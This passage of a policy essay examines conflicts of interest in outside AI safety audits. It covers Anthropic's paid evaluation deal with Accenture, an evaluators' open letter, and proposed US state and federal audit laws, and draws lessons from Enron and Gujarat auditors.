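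Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they have run a joint business group since a deal announced in December 2025. TechInformed reports that the deal involved training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and giving Anthropic's coding tool to tens of thousands of Accenture developers. The companies also planned to sell a joint product that helps large firms adopt the tool.

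This conflict is worse than Andersen's in one respect. Andersen sold services to the company it audited, but Accenture also earns money by helping its own customers use Anthropic's product, Claude, so a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Small fees don't guarantee independence. Enron's fees were tiny beside Andersen's total revenue, as the evaluation fees may be beside Accenture's. The size of the fees relative to Accenture's revenue matters less than how much Faculty, and the people who will write the reports, depend on keeping Anthropic happy.

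Anthropic says it will pay Accenture directly for now because the evaluation work is urgent and nobody has settled how to fund it. In the long run, it wants the money to come from governments or a shared pool. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it test the models.

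Nonprofits that live on donations can't easily supply hundreds of evaluators, and Accenture has a reputation to protect with customers who would suffer if Claude were unsafe. These are reasonable arguments for hiring a large company quickly, but they don't explain why the evaluator had to be one that sells services built on Claude. METR's later access to Anthropic, on its own funding, makes the arrangement safer because METR could repeat some of Faculty's tests. Accenture could also publish how much it earns from Claude and exclude Faculty's evaluators from any bonus that depends on those earnings.

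### The evaluators' open letter

More than 100 researchers and others, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded evaluators published on the day of the Accenture announcement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Its minimum standard is that a developer should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. The letter also calls for developers to invite several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

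Accenture appears to fail the condition that an auditor have no other business with the developer. But the signatories have interests of their own. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and the condition would exclude some of the large consulting companies that might compete with it for access. The condition is still a good one, and Congress imposed a version of it on financial auditors after Enron.

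The letter doesn't rule out a developer choosing and paying its evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. This misses the main lesson from Gujarat, where a plant could put pressure on its auditor without tying the fee to the findings, because it could hire someone else the following year. The letter's ban on rewards could cover a promise of future work, but a developer doesn't have to state such a promise for the evaluator to understand it.

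### Who appoints the auditor under the new rules

Governments have started to require or encourage outside audits, but most of the measures leave developers a good deal of influence over them.

Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from January 2028, but they will check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The developer therefore sets the standard as well as supplying the evidence, and it can pass more easily by promising less in the plan. If it can also choose and replace the auditor, it will have much the same power over the auditor as the plants in Gujarat had.

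An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Two other bills dealt with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and revoke the designation of any that lost its independence from the industry. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits, so they would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. Neither bill was law in July 2026, and any bill that lawmakers hadn't passed by the end of their session on 31 August has to start again.

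In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies decide whom to appoint. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. In October, 400 scientists called for an international oversight body and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under it.

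The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a proposed federal bill that representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the idea of compulsory outside reviews.

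Under the bill, the government would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety work and could revoke the licence of any that verified it poorly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, expects competition to improve the methods. Competition could also reward leniency if developers choose their own verifiers. The threat of losing a licence would help, but auditors in Gujarat already needed the regulator's approval, and most still reported what plant owners wanted. Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

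A licence also doesn't give a verifier any evidence. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification.

Congress could keep the licences but stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and the licensing agency would appoint a verifier with the right skills and no other business with the company. The appointment would last for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The developer could object to an individual on security grounds, but the agency would decide. A second verifier would draw a fresh sample from the session list and repeat part of the work. Because so few organisations are qualified, the agency may have to select verifiers itself at first and introduce a lottery later.
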